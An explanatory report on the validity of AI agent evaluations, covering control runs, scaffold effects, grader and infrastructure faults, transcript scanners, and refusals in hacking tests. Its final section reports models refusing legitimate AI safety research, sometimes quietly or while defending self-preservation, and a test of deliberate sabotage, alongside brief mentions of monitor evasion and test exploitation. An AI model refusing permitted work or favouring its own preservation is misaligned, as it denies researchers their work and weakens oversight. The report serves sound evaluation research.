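The 0.09% is the probability that a sound test would do this badly, not the probability that the test is sound. To calculate the second probability, the evaluators need to estimate how common faults are. Suppose one test in twenty is broken, and a broken test catches planted behaviour in 10% of runs. A broken test would produce three catches or fewer 98.7% of the time. The odds that this test is broken are therefore (0.05 × 0.987) / (0.95 × 0.00086), or about 60 to 1, so it is reasonable to presume a fault even for evaluators who trust their equipment.

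Four catches in ten control runs would not show that a test is working properly, because a test whose detection rate has fallen from 80% to 50% still has an 83% chance of making four or more. If the evaluators require six catches, a test with the full 80% rate fails 3.3% of the time, but the weakened test still passes 38% of the time. With 30 control runs and a minimum of 20 catches, the full-rate test fails 2.6% of the time and the weakened test passes 4.9% of the time. Ten runs are enough to identify a test that detects nothing, but identifying a weakened one takes more. As with other rules about validity, evaluators should choose the number of control runs and the minimum number of catches before they see any results.

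### A control that moved

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a scaffold changes how safe a model appears on standard benchmarks. Six models answered the same 2,617 questions in four configurations, for 62,808 runs in total. In the first configuration, the model answered the question directly. In the second, it worked in a loop with a few simple tools, and in the third, a critic reviewed its answer. In the fourth, called "map-reduce", the model split the question into parts, separate calls to the model answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

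The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Software removed traces of the scaffold and the model's identity from the answers before a judge model scored them. This blinding mattered only for the 19% of answers that the judge scored, since code compared the rest with an answer key. Gringras also published a log of departures from the plan, including a different statistical model, an additional sixth AI model and different output limits.

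The revised analysis excludes 2,696 runs and keeps 60,112. Of the excluded runs, 2,000 were labeled Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Code could score their answers, so a check for crashes would not have caught them.

Map-reduce lowered the overall safety score from 75.9% to 68.6%, or one extra failure per 14 questions. The other two scaffolds lowered it by less than one point. Taken alone, the map-reduce result suggests that dividing a task weakens a model's safety training.

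But Gringras had included TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, as a control. Its factual questions involve no conflict between being helpful and being safe, so Gringras predicted that the scaffolds would not change its scores. Under map-reduce, the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, so something that had little to do with a willingness to cause harm was affecting the answers.

Gringras traced what each call received and found that the multiple-choice options appeared in at most 4% of the prompts for calls that answered parts of a question. The final call still received the whole question, but the scaffold had changed the test as well as the system around the model. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's blog post based on the early figures, reports that restoring the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. But the revised paper's comparison covers only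 two of the four benchmarks, so it cannot show how much of the overall loss came from the missing options and how much came from poorer reasoning.

Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form to measure the effect of answer format directly. The last two rows of the table are comparison tests, which measure knowledge rather than safety.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
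|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist agreeing) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The safety scores differ by about 5 to 20 points between formats. In the early figures, the BBQ score was 83.0% in multiple-choice form, which made its gap 16 points, but that gap has since shrunk to 5.

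The questions about AI were a second negative control, and their average score barely changed between formats or under map-reduce. Gringras first took this as evidence against a general measurement problem, since these questions had gone through the same scaffolds and scoring as the others, but withdraws much of that argument in the revised paper. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the answers to these questions switched between right and wrong, more than on any other benchmark, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The same influence could raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another, so a nearly unchanged average on the control cannot rule it out.

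A negative control's score also has to be able to change. Claude Opus 4.6, answering directly, got 49.2% of the questions about AI right. Each question had two options, so guessing would score about the same, and a scaffold that destroyed the model's knowledge could hardly have lowered the score.

The lack of a significant change does not prove that there was no change. For the main comparisons, Gringras used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin fixed in advance, here 2 points. The data ruled out a larger difference for the overall effects of the tool loop and the critic. Gringras did not establish equivalence for the effect of answer format on the questions about AI.

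By reading raw prompts and replies, Gringras found two scoring errors in a side experiment comparing commercial agent frameworks. In the first, the code that extracted answers looked for a single capital letter, so it read the "I" in replies such as "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. This produced a gap of 48 points between a framework with wordy replies and one with one-letter replies, and fixing the code reduced the gap to 15 points. Submitting a wordy reply with a known correct answer to the grader, as a positive control, could have exposed this error before any model was involved. In the second, the prompts for the bias questions left out the answer options, so models never chose "unknown", which looked like a dramatic increase in bias.

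### Why a passed control is not enough

Planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises on its own. A model told to hide a loss may do it crudely, with one large false entry, while a model that hides one unprompted might spread it over many small entries. People who design planted faults can only include those they think of, and they are often the same people who built the grader. Running the same planted fault ten times mostly shows whether the test detects that fault.

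The difference between a test's detection rates on planted and natural cases can be large enough to change the conclusion. Suppose an agent hides losses in 10% of its runs, and the evaluators observe 30 runs. If the test catches 80% of both planted and natural cases, the chance that it flags nothing is (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)^30, or about 8%. If it catches only 20% of natural cases, that chance rises to about 55%, even though the control runs would look equally good.

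Passing the control is necessary for a negative finding, but not sufficient. If a test misses crude, planted misconduct, there is little reason to expect it to find anything subtler. If it catches the planted misconduct, the evaluators know the test can detect something, but they still don't know how sensitive it is to what they are looking for.

Evaluators can narrow the gap by making the controls harder. They can plant misconduct at several levels of subtlety and report the detection rate for each. They can also ask people who have not seen the grader to design the cases. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends evaluations in which models are given harmful goals and actively try to get past the monitoring, and it treats their success rate as a direct measure of how much opportunity the safeguards leave. Catching such a model is better evidence than catching one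 that makes no effort to hide, but the result covers only the strategies that the model found.

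## Faults in tools, tasks and graders, and how transcripts reveal them

Faults that no control was designed to catch often leave traces in the transcripts of the real runs, such as a repeated error message or a correct answer that the grader rejected. Evaluators can read the transcripts themselves to look for these traces, or have a model do it.

### How a fault becomes a score

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes how an infrastructure fault can turn into a failing score when many agents run at once. Model providers limit how many requests a customer can send. If an agent hits the limit and neither retries nor reports the error, the harness marks its answer as wrong.

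The table shows which way common faults usually push a result.

| Fault | Effect on a capability score | Effect on a count of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable service | Lowers it | Usually lowers it, because the agent does nothing |
| Missing dependency (software the task needs) | Lowers it | Usually lowers it, for the same reason |
| Conflicting instructions | Usually lowers it | Can raise it, if obeying one instruction breaks another |
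| Wrong reference answer | Lowers it for agents that are right, raises it for agents that make the same mistake | Either way |
| Over-strict grader | Lowers it | Lowers it, if the grader recognises only one form of misconduct |
| Timeout | Lowers it | Lowers it, if the misconduct would have come later |

An unreachable service can also make a model look worse behaved than it is. *MANGO Arena* (2026) counts rule violations by language models that order stock for companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of the 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to a model called Luna, which had hit a limit of 20 requests per minute. The simulation treated a failed call as an invalid order, so the company ordered nothing and the log recorded a violation. In the second round, seven DeepSeek calls each used their full 12,000-token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned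 no text. That is arguably the model's own failure, but the model did not decide to break a rule. *MANGO Arena* now counts failed calls separately and recommends that evaluations always distinguish an agent's decisions from cases where it made none.

Missing software can be easy to fix. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity evaluation on which the research lab Transluce raised performance by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked.

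Conflicting instructions are harder to notice because each makes sense alone. The instructions in AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, are to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information. The instructions in the scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used were to return an answer and set a marker to "false". Some models followed the scaffold's instructions and explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as an attempted answer.

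Graders can score correct work too low. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, and this led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026), which uses HCAST to measure the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has since removed 15 tasks from its suite and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily pass by exploiting the test.

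Timeouts can cause many of a benchmark's failures. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, which gives agents jobs to do in a command-line terminal. Under the default limits, more than half of the failed runs had timed out. Two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 differed by 20 percentage points, and a longer time limit closed the gap. With GPT-5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. The original gaps were mostly due to speed, which matters to a customer waiting for an answer but much less to an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do over a weekend. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers recalibrated the limits by running the tasks with ample time, processors and memory, then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and outputs that exceed the token limit.

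Infrastructure faults can affect a large share of runs. To get 768 scored runs, *Accelerate Bench* (2026) set aside another 341 that had ended in model connection failures, cancellations or other infrastructure errors. It selected runs by completion time and status, never by score. If the grader breaks after the agent has finished, *SWE-Residual* (2026) reruns it on the agent's saved work where possible.

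*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps every error in the total. The same five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out during grading for both agents it compares. These errors lower both scores but leave the difference between them unchanged. On another benchmark, it counts two installation errors and a container error (a fault in the isolated environment) as failures of one agent, which lowers only that agent's score. The paper lists the errors, so readers can work out how much they matter.

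### What to look for in a transcript

Kirgis and colleagues classify faults by the conclusion they undermine. People use a score to infer what an agent can do, then whether it would be useful in practice, and then whether it would be safe to deploy. The score can overstate ability if the agent looked up the answers, took a shortcut or tampered with the grader. It can understate ability if the environment obstructed the agent, the grader made errors, or the agent refused or deliberately underperformed.

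Even an accurate score may not predict usefulness. For example, the scaffold may limit the model's performance, or the output may pass the tests but be too poor to use. In one cited study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed a coding benchmark. An agent can also pass a task after doing something dangerous, such as breaking a security policy, which a grader that checks only the final result will miss.

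They propose four principles for analysing transcripts:

1. **Define the validity target.** The purpose determines how much proof the analysis needs. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. To estimate how much a fault lowered the pass rate, evaluators need to know how often their method raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases.
2. **Confirm that the record is complete enough.** Nobody can judge whether an agent cheated without seeing all the instructions it received.
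3. **Get labels that people have validated.** Evaluators write a rubric, refine it on some transcripts and then compare its labels with human judgements on others.
4. **Quantify the link between labels and outcomes.** Evaluators should compare how often a problem appears in passes and in failures before they say that it affected the score.

The log review by Kapoor and colleagues shows why the fourth principle matters. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. They then analysed failures in 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour described in a rubric. One rubric described environment barriers, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a software package that the agent could not load.

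| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |

These figures don't show that the barriers caused 40% or more of the failures. More than a quarter of the successful SciCode runs, meaning those that passed at least one part of a task, also met a barrier. On AssistantBench, the contrast comes partly from the rubric, which flagged runs that ended without a final answer and so could hardly succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that removing a barrier might only expose the agent's next mistake. Testing this would have required saving the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correcting the error and resuming the run, which they did not have the resources to do.

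Failed tool calls are even weaker evidence of why a run failed. On SciCode, they appeared in 98% of the failed runs and in every successful one. An evaluator who read only the failed runs might have blamed the tools for nearly all of them.

The review also exposed a fault that raised scores. The official τ-bench repository includes a "few-shot" scaffold, which puts worked examples in the model's prompt. Docent showed that the file of examples contained actual tasks from the benchmark, so the models saw test material during the test. Kapoor and colleagues excluded all of these runs, which had cost about $1,000. The fault caused no error message, and even an unusually good score would not have revealed it.

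People who checked samples of Docent's flags confirmed 87% to 100% of them, depending on the rubric. The researchers did not measure how many real cases Docent missed, because confirming that a long transcript contains no problem takes much more work than checking a flag.

### Removing faulty tasks and repairing them

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. In each task, a simulated customer makes a request, and the agent has to follow the airline's written policy and update its database. They tested 13 models and measured consistency with a score called pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts. For *T* tasks, with *c* successes in *n* attempts at a task, the estimate is

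pass^5 = (1/*T*) × Σ [C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5)],

where the sum runs over the tasks and C again counts combinations. With exactly five attempts, a task counts as 1 if all five succeed and 0 otherwise.

The researchers first wrote a rubric based on tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively badly. Two judge models then read each failed run together with the policy and the reference answer. Under the rubric, a failure counted as the benchmark's fault only if the agent had followed the policy, reasonably satisfied the customer, and failed for a reason best explained by a flaw in the task. The researchers also checked every task by hand.

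Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors. In nine, the reference answer broke the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that did not qualify for cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a tool that was supposed to upgrade a customer's cabin but changed only the price. Excluding all 25 raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

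Removing half the tasks nearly doubles a score if agents scored almost nothing on that half, and this accounts for most of the rise. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks amounts to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks amounts to 10.0. The excluded half had therefore contributed only 0.4 tasks, a pass^5 of 1.6%. The search started from tasks that agents rarely passed, so a large rise was likely.

The faults are still real, because a task whose reference answer breaks its own policy is faulty whatever the agents score on it. But the rubric stopped as soon as it reached a run that had passed, so the search could not find tasks that were too easy to pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can pass some airline tasks by doing nothing, and any of those among the remaining 25 still inflate the corrected score.

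Excluding the tasks also changed what was measured, because the 40.0% covers only the 25 tasks that remained. It represents performance on airline customer service as the benchmark's designers conceived it only if agents would do about as well on repaired versions of the other 25. Kirgis and colleagues' conclusion that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by nearly half depends on that assumption. If the excluded tasks were also harder, the true figure is below 40.0%.

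Evidence from Terminal-Bench suggests that faulty tasks can be harder than sound ones. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, although its creators had reviewed it extensively before release. Of those 28 tasks, 19 were hard, 7 were medium and 2 were easy, so removing them would have made the benchmark easier. Some had more than one kind of fault. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the grader disagreed. For example, one grader required every byte of a database file to stay the same, but the instructions never mentioned this. In 43%, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since its release. In 29%, the environment was inadequate, for instance because it had too little memory.

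Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks and tested 19 agents on both versions. Some agents gained more than 10 percentage points, and some moved by up to three places in the ranking, although the overall order stayed similar. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. The researchers point out that repairing a hard task does little for an agent that can rarely solve hard tasks. The faults had therefore hidden part of the difference between strong and weak agents. In a safety evaluation, such faults would most understate the abilities of the strongest models, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

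Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed fixes for faulty tasks only loosened the check that had failed, which can make an over-strict grader accept wrong work. They required each repaired task to accept every solution that meets the written instructions and reject the rest. When a limit was too tight, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed.

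Careful reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had independently audited the same 50 airline tasks and flagged 24. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25, including 20 of those 24, so the two teams agreed on 41 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues published their verdict and reason for each faulty task, so others can recompute the scores with a different list.

The transcripts also revealed a weakness that pass^5 does not measure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

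### Faults outside the transcript

Some faults occur after the agent has finished, in software that the transcript doesn't record. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found one in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers had run nine models on the τ-bench airline tasks with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and a general-purpose one called Generalist. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower, which suggested that making an agent general-purpose greatly reduces its accuracy.

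The cause was how Generalist ended its conversations. The benchmark's grader runs only if the agent uses a tool that closes the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist usually sent a final message and exited, so the customer never sent the signal. The grader therefore ran in only 51% of Generalist's runs, compared with 98% for the other scaffold, and the harness stored the ungraded runs as failures.

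Liu graded the missing runs by replaying the agents' recorded actions under the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. On these tasks, the rule passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, so the corrected score still includes passes that an agent could get by doing nothing. On tasks that do require a change, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and the agent had made the required change in each of the 23 newly passed runs.

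Liu also found that the published records of the agents' actions were unreliable. To check an agent's work, the grader carries out the reference solution in the same simulated environment, which added those steps to the agent's list of actions. The grader's steps appeared in 68% of the 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct solution. A person or a model reading such a record would credit the agent with work it never did. Liu separated the agent's steps from the grader's by comparing the records with the raw logs of each model's tool calls.

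Regrading old runs with new software can create further faults. The regrading command in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, misidentified the type of agent in four files and rebuilt their environment without the simulated customer's tools. The command printed warnings but still reported scores, which were 59 to 82 points lower than before.

The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings about their site within five weeks and added notes beside the results, but left the archived numbers unchanged. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of runs that the grader scored. Readers would have had a warning before anyone opened a transcript if the leaderboard had shown that share, 51%, beside Generalist's accuracy.

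### How well transcript scanners work

Reading thousands of long transcripts takes more time than most teams have, so some evaluators use a transcript scanner, a language model with a rubric that flags possible problems. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for four flaws that they adapted from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist:

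- **Tool failure:** a tool or service that the task requires does not work.
- **Answer format ambiguity:** the instructions don't make clear what form the answer should take, so the grader may reject correct work.
- **Guessing vulnerability:** an agent has a fair chance of passing by guessing.
- **Ground truth access:** the agent can see the answer or other information that it should not have.

The first two usually lower scores, and the last two raise them. Each scanner rates a transcript from 0 to 3. A 0 means no evidence of the flaw, 1 means ambiguous evidence, 2 means a clear flaw that did not change whether the agent passed, and 3 means a clear flaw that did. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or 3 as a flag.

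Clear flaws were rare in the development transcripts, so they created some flaws themselves. For tool failures, they made a tool return errors or time out, or they removed it. For format ambiguity, they deleted the format requirements from the instructions. For ground truth access, they gave the agent the correct solution in a hidden message and then removed that message from the transcript.

The last method exposed a limit of scanners. Agents given the correct solution often ignored it and worked through the task honestly, and some of them failed. Their transcripts rarely showed clearly that they had the answer, so scanners had little to detect. When the researchers told agents to announce that they knew the answer, the scanners almost always flagged the transcript, but real cases are usually less obvious.

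The researchers then froze the scanners and tested them on benchmark runs without artificial flaws. Flaws were rare there too, so a random sample would have contained few. They therefore aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and weighted the results to represent the full set. For example, if people reviewed 25 of 500 unflagged transcripts, each one counted as 20. In total, 742 transcripts were reviewed.

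In the table, precision is the share of flags that the human reviewers confirmed, and recall is the share of real flaws that the scanner flagged.

| Flaw | Transcripts reviewed | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6 precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 333 | 39% | 70% | 62% | 42% |
| Answer format ambiguity | 163 | 37% | 25% | 31% | 45% |
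| Guessing vulnerability | 79 | 62% | 93% | 69% | 44% |
| Tool failure | 167 | 16% | 74% | 12% | 17% |

The GPT-5.4 scanner found nearly all the tasks open to guessing and about three-quarters of the tool failures, but only about one in six of its tool failure flags was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed most of the tool failures. Mohl and colleagues suggest that failed commands are common in agent runs and that a scanner often can't identify which ones the benchmark's designers intended. Counting a flag from either model raised recall for format ambiguity to 61%, with 30% precision.

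The estimates are rough. The reviewers confirmed only 10 tool failures, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's recall on that flaw runs from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while they worked, which may have biased them towards agreeing with the scanners and made the results look better.

Scanner performance varied a lot between benchmarks. For each benchmark, Mohl and colleagues publish the share of transcripts flagged but not precision or recall, and they warn that they reviewed too few transcripts from each to be sure of the differences. They report that on CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 flagged missing software as a tool failure, although installing it is part of the task. On τ²-bench, it mistook ordinary messages from the simulated customer for leaked answers. On CVE-Bench, the scanners flagged almost every transcript for ground truth access, because a hacking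 agent is supposed to look for hidden information. Scanners will probably raise many false alarms of this kind in safety evaluations that use hacking tasks.

The scanners also found real faults. Some CORE-Bench tasks ask for a label from a chart, and agents could read that label in the plotting code without running the analysis. Others ask for the colour of a line and reject "light blue" when the reference answer is "blue".

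### How many clean transcripts are enough

If reviewers read a batch of transcripts and find no flaws, the benchmark may be sound or they may have read too few. Suppose a flaw appears in 5% of transcripts, and a reviewer who reads a flawed transcript notices the flaw with probability *s*. Each transcript then leads to a detection with probability 0.05*s*. If the transcripts are independent, the chance of detecting nothing in *n* of them is (1 − 0.05*s*)^*n*. To rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

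(1 − 0.05*s*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05*s*).

Mohl and colleagues use cautious values of *s* = 0.8 for human reviewers and *s* = 0.5 for scanners. These give *n* = 74 and *n* = 119, which they round to about 75 and 120. Ruling out a lower rate, 2.5%, takes 239 transcripts at *s* = 0.5. The paper gives 199, but that is the number for a rate of 3%.

Their own test shows that assuming a recall of 0.5 is not always cautious. GPT-5.4's recall for format ambiguity was 25%, so ruling out a 5% rate would take 239 transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall for tool failures was 17%, which raises the number to 351. If an evaluator relied on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find tool failures and stopped at 120 transcripts, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no flags even if 5% of the transcripts contained one.

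The formula also assumes that someone checks every flag and dismisses the false ones, and that the transcripts are independent. Mohl and colleagues expect their assumptions to have only a modest effect in most cases, but independence matters a lot when the fault is in the task itself. Suppose 120 transcripts come from ten runs of each of 12 tasks, drawn from a large benchmark in which 5% of tasks are faulty. The chance that all 12 tasks are sound is 54%, and in that case even a perfect reviewer would find nothing. Reading a few transcripts from many tasks is therefore more likely to uncover faulty tasks than reading many transcripts from a few tasks.

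### Whether a model judge only moves the problem

Critics of automated transcript analysis argue that if evaluators can't trust an agent's score without checking it, they shouldn't trust another model's verdict on the transcript either. Checking that verdict with a third model would produce another verdict to check, and so on without end. The analysis also costs money that could pay for more runs or tasks.

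Kirgis and colleagues answer that judging is easier than acting. An agent must behave coherently over thousands of steps, while a judge must only look for one specified behaviour in a fixed text, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. On cost, they point out that a judge reads a transcript only a few times while the evaluators refine the rubric, and they think close reading of a few transcripts is worth more than additional runs. They say that transcript analysis provides a useful signal at a reasonable cost, not that it solves evaluation.

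Model judges have had mixed success at finding faults. In the airline study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 tasks that the researchers judged faulty and GPT-5 flagged 23, but they also flagged 9 and 12 tasks, respectively, that the researchers had not judged faulty. Judges did less well in other studies. Mohl and colleagues' two scanner models agreed about tool failures only slightly more often than chance would predict. Buchanan and colleagues had agents audit Terminal-Bench. The agents flagged 71% of the tasks that were eventually repaired, and 57% of the tasks they flagged were repaired. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because the audit helped decide which tasks to repair.

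Evaluators can end the regress of judges checking judges when a question can be settled without one. Buchanan and colleagues' cheaper auditing models often disagreed about whether a task had broken since its release, so the researchers relied on running the reference solution. Liu replayed recorded actions through the grader. A person can read the plotting code to see whether it contains the answer. These checks make false alarms tolerable, because a wrong flag takes some time to check but need not change the result.

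When a scanner finds nothing, evaluators have no comparable way to settle the matter. A scan that finds nothing is evidence that a fault is absent only to the extent that evaluators know the scanner's recall for that fault on that kind of task. Mohl and colleagues found that measuring recall takes many confirmed examples, and they wanted about 100 for each flaw. If one transcript in ten has the flaw, finding 100 examples by random sampling means reading about 1,000 transcripts. Until someone has measured recall, evaluators can use a scanner to find faults but not to certify that a benchmark has none.

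## Refusals, filtered answers and runs the model gives up

Even when every tool works, a run can measure nothing because the model never makes a real attempt. The model may decline the task, a filter may block its answer, or the model may stop and ask for help. Many harnesses record all three as ordinary failures.

### Five ways to end without an answer

| Ending | What the transcript shows | How harnesses usually score it |
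|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | The model states that it won't do the task, sometimes in the answer field | Failure or wrong answer |
| Quiet refusal | The model stops, submits an empty answer or signals that it has finished, with little or no work beforehand | Failure, in a run that seems to have ended normally |
| Filter block | An empty message, a policy notice or a log entry about content filtering | Failure, unless the harness labels blocks separately |
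| Resignation | Real work, followed by a claim that the task is impossible or a request for help | Failure |
| Unusable format | A response that the grader can't read | Wrong answer |

Explicit refusals are the easiest to find because models tend to use stock phrases that a keyword search can pick up. A model that refuses without saying so can look like one that gave up, since both stop working. To tell them apart, evaluators can check whether the model did any useful work before it stopped. A filtered answer may not show whether the model was willing to respond, because separate software can block an answer that the model was ready to give.

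A refusal to attack the server is the desired outcome in a test of safeguards, but it hides the model's skill in a capability evaluation. In a propensity evaluation, a refusal can leave the question unanswered. If the imaginary bookkeeping agent refuses to keep the accounts, nobody learns whether it would have hidden the loss, but a grader that counts only misconduct will still record the run as clean.

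### Refusals in 6,390 hacking transcripts

UK AISI looked for these endings in a case study of its own hacking tests. It tested nine models that two developers had released between February 2024 and May 2025. It did not name the models, labelling them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. It ran each model ten times on each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts.

Each agent had a terminal, a Python tool, two tools for analysing compiled programs and a tool for submitting the flag. It could submit unlimited guesses. A run ended when the agent found the flag, used 2.5 million tokens or exceeded its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Whenever the model wrote a message without calling a tool, the scaffold inserted a prompt to continue.

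Pass rates rose steadily. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. The researchers then read some of the failed transcripts from ten tasks and used simple programs to measure the full set.

About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed the apology into the submission tool. The scaffold marked it as an incorrect flag and returned that result, and the model apologised again. B4 called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 runs, an average of 85 per run.

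A check on whether the agent was using its tools would have missed this problem, because the refusals were tool calls. B4 called a tool in nearly every message, as the instructions required. The problem was visible in the length of the transcripts and the separate count for each tool.

A keyword search found a stock refusal in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage policy notice in 31% of B5's. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short summary of the study, reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered the provider's policy detector in 30%. In the full case study, however, the 10% and the 31% both belong to B5. Anyone who cites "30%" from this study therefore needs to state which model and which event they mean.

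The search counted every transcript that contained the text at least once. B4's affected runs consisted almost entirely of refusals, but a run with a single policy notice may still have included a real attempt. B5 was also one of the two models that solved 55% of the tasks. Its notices are a reason to read the affected transcripts, but they don't show that 31% of its runs were invalid.

A1, B2 and B3 gave up after working on the problem. They declared tasks impossible, summarised their progress and stopped, or asked the user for help, although their instructions were to work without a user. In one message, A1 blamed missing program files. Evaluators should check such claims, because if the files really were missing, a fault in the task caused the failure.

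To measure resignation, UK AISI had GPT-4.1 separately label each message the agents wrote on ten unsolved tasks. Between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 expressed resignation, for example by saying that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. These figures are approximate because UK AISI only spot-checked the labels. Long messages became more common as A1, B2 and B3's runs went on, and tended to appear where the agent had stopped using its tools.

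B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and according to UK AISI's summary, two agents did so in fewer than 50%. Every message without a tool call triggered another prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the context window. The researchers suspect that low tool use is correlated with resignation, and think better prompts might have raised tool use.

This makes resignation harder to classify than refusal. It is a failure of this model with this scaffold, but weak evidence about the most the model could do, since a small change to the prompt might have kept it working. UK AISI suggests defining the problem as failures that would disappear with slightly more effort to draw out the model's ability.

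UK AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted, and that B4's pass rate might otherwise have been much higher. How much higher depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If B4 could solve a task in 20% of real attempts, it would have an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If it refused three of the ten, the chance would fall only to 79%. But if B4 used the same number of refusals to refuse every attempt at some tasks, it would score zero on about 21 of the 71, even if it could solve them. Evaluators should therefore report refusals for each task as well as for each model.

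### Sabotage tests that models declined to take

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They placed each model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant. The model might be asked to produce training data that would make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and it could deliberately do the work badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation, writing the users' messages and the tool outputs.

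They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which they call Opus 4.5 Preview. A grader model flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People read some of the flagged runs and judged each one they read to be a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. There was no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

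Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused to do safety research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. UK AISI measured refusals again in a later round of tests, which Anthropic reports in its system card (a published account of a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 refused in 62% of interactions about safety research, Opus 4.5 in 60% and Opus 4.6 in 26%.

When the models refused, they sometimes objected to the research itself, for example on the grounds that self-preservation is valid for a model in some circumstances. Sometimes they said that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training, or that people should approve such far-reaching changes first. The purpose of the research affected refusals most, while whether it would change the tested model or a different one made no overall difference.

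These refusals also occurred outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help Souly and colleagues format text for their study, replying that it did not want to assist with research that involves deception or measures harmful capabilities.

In scenarios without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused quietly. Without having attempted the task, they called a tool to signal that they had finished. The simulation then sent notices asking them to continue, and after two or three, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did the work.

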